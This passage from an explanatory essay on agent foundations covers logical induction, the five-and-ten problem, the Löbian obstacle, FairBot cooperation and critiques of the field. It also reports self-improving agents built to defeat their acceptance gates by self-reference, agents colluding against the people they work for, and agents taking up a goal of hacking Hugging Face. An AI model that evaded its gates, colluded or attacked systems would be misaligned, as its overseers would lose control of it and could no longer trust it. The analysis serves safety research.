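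More computing power would not close the gap. Demski and Garrabrant explain that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem prevents any computable assignment of probabilities from agreeing with all the consequences of a theory as rich as PA. If an agent starts with an imperfect assignment and updates it on each new theorem, its probabilities can swing back and forth forever. A theory for Emmy therefore has to allow some incoherence and define which kinds are acceptable.

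### Prices for unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues answer this question with a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A slow deductive process outputs theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

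A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. Its running time on day n can grow only as fast as some polynomial in n. The trader's shares have a possible value for each assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the published theorems and the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no such trader can exploit.

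Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and then makes 50 cents every day after that, so these prices do not form a logical inductor. A trader who knows nothing about the subject can also guarantee a profit by buying both a sentence and its negation if together they cost less than $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for setting such prices. It simulates more and more traders and combines them into one. On day n it looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the total gain over all days cannot exceed $1. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if each trader's orders change continuously as prices change.

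This condition removes the jump that lets builders defeat a map. Let χ be the sentence "My price today is below 50 cents", with a new version of χ each day. Buyers make money if the price is below 50 cents, because χ is then true, and sellers make money otherwise. Without the condition, a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, so there would be no price at which it did not trade. A continuous trader has to reduce its orders gradually as the price nears the point where it switches from buying to selling, and at that point it does not trade.

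Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of χ tends to 50 cents, or to whatever other threshold the sentence names. Each day's χ is either true or false, and anyone who calculates the price precisely enough can find out which. But the price is so close to 50 cents that the traders cannot tell which side it is on. The reflective oracle gives a random answer at the threshold, whereas the logical inductor's prices are determined and only look random to traders with limited time.

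The logical induction algorithm is extremely slow, and no program can calculate how long its probabilities will take to become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compare them with idealised theories like the one behind AIXI. Levine suggests using them in games between programs that can read each other's code, where an agent could assign a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" before anyone has proved or disproved it.

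### Self-trust without Löb's theorem

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise their self-trust theorem roughly as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least about p. This looks like the general principle □φ → φ that Löb's theorem rules out, with later confidence in place of proof.

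The difference is that self-trust is approximate and makes an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be "My later price will be below 50 cents", and suppose that the later price is exactly 50 cents. Then φ is false, so on this supposition the inductor gives φ a probability near 0, despite its later price. An exact rule of trust would get this case wrong, so the theorem uses a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p. If the inductor instead supposes that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of roughly one half.

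This trust is a pattern in the prices. It doesn't trigger Löb's theorem, because the theory doesn't gain □φ → φ as an axiom or a theorem. The prices follow a similar pattern for the consistency of PA. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor learns from experience to give "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" a price that tends to $1 as n grows. But the price of "PA is consistent", which concerns proofs of every length, converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

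This partly answers the Löbian obstacle by showing that a reasoner can stay consistent while trusting conclusions it has not yet reached. But the theorem covers only beliefs, and an agent that hands over to a successor also needs to know that the successor will choose well.

### Taking the 5 again

An agent can use a logical inductor to estimate its expected payoff if it takes the 5 and if it takes the 10. It takes the 5 if that looks better and otherwise takes the 10. There is a logical inductor with which the agent settles on taking the 5, even though it faces the same choice every day.

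Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional contracts, which return the stake if their condition is not met, to bet that taking the 5 will pay 5 and that taking the 10 will pay 0. The other traders are too poor to move these prices much, so the agent takes the 5. It has relied on a spurious counterfactual about the 10, although no spurious proof was involved. The trader was right about the 5 and its contract about the 10 is cancelled, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The trading criterion does not rule this out, because nobody can profit from correcting the price of a contract that never pays.

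The example relies on a trader designed to cause trouble, and other logical inductors may do better. But the definition permits this inductor, so being a logical inductor does not guarantee a sensible choice. Giving other traders enough money to keep some probability on every action does not help, because the troublesome trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10, not if the market merely gives that action some probability.

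One partial fix is to require that every sentence proved so far cost exactly $1 and that prices obey the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". In the simple five-and-ten problem, it is easy to prove that if the agent takes the 10, the payoff is 10. This proof sets the expected payoff from taking the 10 at 10, whatever the rich trader bets. The fix does not cover problems in which the agent has no time to prove what each action leads to and has to generalise from experience, which are the problems for which an agent would want a logical inductor.

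Epsilon-exploration can provide the missing experience, so the agent learns to take the 10 almost every time. But exploration fails if the payoff also depends on what the inductor predicts. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus of 100 times the probability the inductor assigned to the agent taking the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would receive about 105. Because the inductor cannot foresee exploration, the bonus on any given day is the same whichever bill the agent takes, so the 10 always looks better by 5. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and receives little more than 10.

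Benson-Tilsen sketched a way to train logical inductors on counterfactuals, but expected that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" as well. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends judging actions by conditional expectations, arguing that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose estimate of what an action would lead to differs from its expectation conditional on taking that action. The post accepts, however, that agents which follow conditional expectations still do silly things in the Troll Bridge problem.

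No definite road map is consistent with what the builders do, but a probabilistic one is. The five-and-ten problem has the opposite difficulty, because the agent has too many consistent answers. "I take the 5, and the 10 would have paid nothing" is consistent with everything the agent sees, and so is "I take the 10, and it pays 10". Allowing probabilistic answers as well does not help the agent choose. Reflective oracles make self-prediction consistent for agents with unlimited computing power, and logical inductors do the same, in the long run, for reasoners that a computer could in principle run. To evaluate actions they don't take, the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues rely on a model that someone has given them, and an agent with a logical inductor still needs proof or exploration to correct its prices for such actions.

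## The view that the problem is irrelevant to deep learning, and the replies

Researchers designed the agents discussed so far on paper and know exactly how each one reasons. In deep learning, engineers instead train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, by adjusting the weights until the network does well at some task. Nobody specifies how the network should reason, so critics doubt that theorems about agents that search for proofs help much in understanding trained networks.

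In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah claimed with some confidence that updateless decision theory and logical induction have little to do with understanding AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Shah thought ordinary machine learning explained those systems better. Shah also claimed, less confidently, that whatever agent foundations had discovered by the time the first powerful AI systems arrived would not help much with understanding those systems either.

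### Whether Löb's theorem applies to trained networks

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who worked on machine learning and program verification, had already argued in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle was a strange place to start. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well, and he had seen no argument that this would be harder for AI systems. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can do so for every program. An AI that rewrites itself can choose changes that are easy to check. It could, for example, sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that might occur. Checking a new version would then be a finite calculation.

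Benja Fallenstein replied that MIRI's argument did not depend on there being programs nobody can analyse. MIRI's work started from an AI that accepts a change only when given a proof that the change is safe. The problem arises when this AI has to approve a successor that will approve its own successors, perhaps for a million generations. The first AI cannot inspect the millionth design, which will use principles it does not understand, so it would have to trust its successors' proofs in general, and the Löbian obstacle prevents this. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not face this obstacle, but thought it too unreliable for a system that makes billions of changes to itself. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew that might give enough confidence in each change.

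So the theorem's relevance came to depend on a forecast about engineering, which has not come true so far. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change raises its expected reward. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed current self-improving systems and found that their designers have given up this guarantee. The systems rely instead on statistical estimates or external test scores.

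In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer thought the obstacle would probably disappear for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kind of evidence people use. Another expected AI systems to use logic where it helped, but not to work fundamentally by proving theorems. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, accepted much of this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), writing that "practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for making exact claims about what a program will do.

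The two sides therefore largely agree on the narrow point that trained networks do not reliably meet the conditions under which Löb's theorem applies to beliefs, such as being aware of what they believe. Zhang and colleagues describe conflicting experiments on self-knowledge in language models. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models were no better at predicting their own settings than those of a different model.

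Language models can now write very long formal proofs, but they still do not choose what to write by first proving that it would be better than the alternatives. For *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

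Soares did not think this made the research irrelevant. He argued that a heuristic that approximates a failing method will probably fail too, and that "diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems." Diagonalization means constructing a case that does the opposite of what a procedure predicts, as the road builders do with the map.

A result in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) supports Soares on this. It concerns an AI agent that proposes changes to itself and an automated gate, such as a set of tests or a reviewing model, that accepts or rejects them. Suppose the current agent fails some task. A proposed replacement can obtain its own source code by quining and run the gate on itself. It then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way. This applies to any gate that always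 reaches a decision, even one that doesn't use logic or hold beliefs. A gate that makes random choices cannot keep its chance of error to one third or less on every proposal either. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome replacement harder to construct, but the replacement still exists.

This is a worst case, and Moser and colleagues do not claim that any existing system produces such replacements. Their argument uses Kleene's work on self-referential programs instead of Löb's theorem. It supports the general claim that self-reference can cause trouble even without proofs, but it does not establish how often a trained network would have that trouble.

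Trained networks are also only partly embedded agents. Within one conversation, a language model looks much like Alexei, since it receives and produces text while its weights stay fixed. Over longer periods it is more like Emmy, because its answers influence what people do and write, and developers train later models partly on conversations with earlier ones.

### Whether the theory is meant to describe real systems

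Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought the dispute depended on an assumption he called realism about rationality. Physics has a simple, exact definition of momentum that applies to everything that moves. Evolutionary fitness is a useful idea too, but nobody can write down the fitness function of an actual animal, because every animal lives in slightly different surroundings. Ngo thought MIRI treated rationality like momentum, and he suspected it was more like fitness. In that case, a theory of perfect rationality might make no more sense than a theory of the perfectly fit animal.

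Abram Demski replied that MIRI's view was closer to the comparison with fitness, and that the work's value did not depend much on which comparison was right. Biologists find fitness important even though they cannot calculate it exactly. Before Darwin, they had good reason to want a theory that explained the similarities among animals, and a theory of agency could do the same for things that pursue goals. Demski also denied that agent foundations is mainly about perfect rationality. The field inherited that ideal from Bayesian decision theory and has been trying to replace it with something that fits inside the physical world. Logical induction, for instance, drops logical omniscience, though Demski admitted it is still far from practical.

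Ngo's answer distinguished how a thing works from what it is. Physicists learned how voltage, current and resistance are related before anyone knew that electricity is a flow of electrons. Ngo now accepted that MIRI was asking what intelligence is, but still thought it was looking for the answer in the wrong place. The main insights behind the theory of evolution seem to have come from observing real organisms, and it is unclear that imagining animals with endless lives or endless offspring would have produced them. By the same reasoning, researchers would find out what intelligence is by studying how actual minds and machines work. Ngo liked the point that embedded agency is about limited reasoners, but objected that if the ideal is incoherent, gradually making it more realistic may not help.

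Shah added a practical argument. Engineers can build on an exact theory because its predictions stay reliable even when many are combined. Satellite navigation, for example, depends on relativity. Better accounts of what makes particular animals fit have had no comparable effect on everyday life. Someone who wants to know how antidepressants work does better to study what happens when an animal takes one than to study what makes the animal fit.

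Other defenders have described the aim as removing confusion. Paul Christiano agreed in 2013 that MIRI had overstated the importance of one of his own results on self-reference. But he argued that nobody had a formal account of the ordinary thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs match reality", and that people's ability to think it does not explain how it works. Soares wrote that MIRI usually chose problems by imagining that it had a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for obstacles to designing a safe AI that would remain even then, rather than by working backwards from an imagined disaster. When a simple model of good reasoning broke down on self-reference, MIRI took this as a sign of a deeper gap in the model. One reviewer had suggested giving an agent enough extra axioms to trust some large, fixed number of successors. Soares replied that this would avoid the breakdown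 without fixing the gap.

A theory meant to remove confusion can study agents that search for proofs even though no real system does. Idealisation is normal in machine learning as well. The theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function allows the network to be as large as necessary. But the theory's proponents still have to show that it has made something clearer. One researcher in the field used Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor behind AIXI, to predict that language models would do reasonably well at continuing the output of random programs without special training, and they did. That is some evidence for starting from ideals, but Solomonoff induction assumes a predictor that is separate from its environment. The work on Löb's theorem has so far produced no comparable prediction about a trained network.

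### Whether the theory could arrive in time

Even a correct theory might come too late. Some people at MIRI hoped to find an ideal reasoner that would be to real AI what the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine of maximum efficiency, is to real engines. Shah was unsure whether such a reasoner exists. If it does, researchers would still have to find it, understand it deeply and use it to improve machine learning before somebody built powerful AI by other means. Shah would be surprised to see them succeed if powerful AI came soon, and was undecided about whether they would if it took much longer.

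One reply at the time was that older theories, such as causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory, had strongly influenced how people built AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Work on embedded agency might have as much influence if it succeeded as well as those theories had. Shah agreed that the second claim would be false if work on embedded agency succeeded and significantly shaped the first powerful systems.

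By that test the claim has held up. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and developers did not need a theory of embedded agency to build them. Also in 2026, Levine wrote that current training methods produce systems whose engineers can often follow their thinking only by reading the text the systems write while reasoning. Soares had been more optimistic in 2016 that basic research could change what kind of transformative AI came first, but so far it has not.

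However, a theory that isn't needed to build AI might still be needed to make it safe. Shah drew this distinction too. If powerful AI were impossible without agent foundations, neglecting the field would do little harm, because nobody could build the AI until the theory existed. Neglect would be dangerous if people could build the AI without the theory and the result was a catastrophe. Soares and the reviewers agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of the first AI systems smarter than humans. Soares thought their real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding.

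Evidence from 2026 gives some support to Soares's concern. In July 2026, according to Levine, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. Investigators relied on readable transcripts of the agents' reasoning to learn how the agents planned the attack. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing down their steps, which would deprive investigators of this evidence.

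But the need for better understanding doesn't by itself show a need for Löb's theorem. Levine's list of useful mathematics includes logic, but also the algebra of the concepts a network learns and the question of which algorithm training selects. One of the 2016 reviewers preferred work on fixed, existing systems, such as double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular method for learning from rewards, systematically overestimates how good situations are. Double Q-learning is a corrected version that improved the performance of deep networks. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected other researchers to do it anyway and thought MIRI could add more by taking up neglected problems. That was a reasonable way to divide the work in 2016, but the argument is weaker now that powerful systems exist and the neglected problems have no known connection to how those systems fail.

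### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem has its clearest use so far in open-source game theory, which studies players that can read each other's source code. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a simple program called CliqueBot avoids mutual defection by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. It therefore defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code.

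FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

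1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates. The first FairBot finds it and cooperates.
3. There is also a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, so the second one does the same.
4. Both cooperate, so P is true.

PA can carry out this argument from the two source codes, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it also proves P, and both programs find the proofs they need. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof makes an agent take the smaller bill in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leaves both players better off. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. An opponent cannot exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, as long as PA proves only true statements about what the programs do.

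This FairBot has no limit on its search, so it may never stop. Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. Two of these cooperate for every large enough k, though one might expect them to search until they reach the limit and then defect. Their cooperation follows from the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this result in Lean, along with the outcomes of many other pairings. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* gives hand-written, machine-checked proofs for matches among nine such programs. It is still unknown how large k has to be. Levine lists a general form of this question as an open problem: given the length of the shortest proof of □P → P, how long can the shortest proof of P be? A programmer could use a good upper bound with explicit numbers to decide how much searching to allow. At present the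 theorem guarantees only that some search limit is large enough.

Duclaux and colleagues also found matches whose outcome they could not determine. In one, FairBot with a length limit of k meets a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is a certain third program. The search fails because the opponent is FairBot, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot must find a proof of at most k symbols that the other program's search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing. Such a proof exists because there are only finitely many cases to check, but it may be longer than k symbols.

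If it does fit, the formal system can also prove, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of about that length. Gödel's second theorem only rules out a proof that there are no contradictions of any length, and nobody knows how short the proofs for particular lengths can be. FairBot might therefore cooperate in this match, or it might defect against a program that cooperates with it.

Levine sees open-source games as a natural model for AI agents that do business with one another, but also warns that agents that can read each other's code might cooperate against the people they work for in ways those people could not detect. But FairBot needs a proof about its opponent, and it is hard to prove such things about the weights of a large network. The theorem seems more likely to apply to short programs that agents write to act for them. Another approach is to run the opponent's code and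 respond to what it does. A program that does this sometimes cooperates without running the opponent's code, so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever. Its supporters consider this approach more robust than searching for proofs.

### Self-improving models without proofs of safety

The Löbian obstacle also appears in the two 2026 papers on self-improvement already mentioned. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate itself well enough to predict what a change will do. They treat the obstacle as one of two formal barriers, along with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide in every case whether a change to a program is an improvement.

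Their proposed system runs a simulation of itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result and modifies its code accordingly. It needs only approximate trust in its successor over those T steps, and does not try to prove that the successor reasons soundly. This avoids the obstacle by requiring less than Fallenstein wanted, since a successor can behave well for T steps and badly afterwards. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system cannot certify all the consequences of its own changes. They conclude that people must enforce safety limits from outside, through controls the system cannot rewrite.

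Moser and colleagues mention the Löbian obstacle only as related work. Their gate tests what a new version does, so they leave aside how an agent could come to trust a successor's reasoning. They do show that a gate that accepts only changes with a valid proof of improvement never approves a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones.

A limit on testing time removes the self-referential difficulty. Suppose the gate runs each of a fixed number of proposals for at most T steps and accepts one that scores better within that time. A proposal that tries to run the gate cannot finish in time, because the gate takes more than T steps. The gate can then find an improvement whenever one of the proposals has a better timed score.

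The timed score can still mislead. Imagine an agent that solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them, so it scores 0 out of 10. Each update makes it fast on one task and causes it to fail another. After five updates, all of which passed the gate, the timed score has risen to 5, but the agent can now solve only five tasks even with unlimited time. This failure involves no self-reference or deliberate deception. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.
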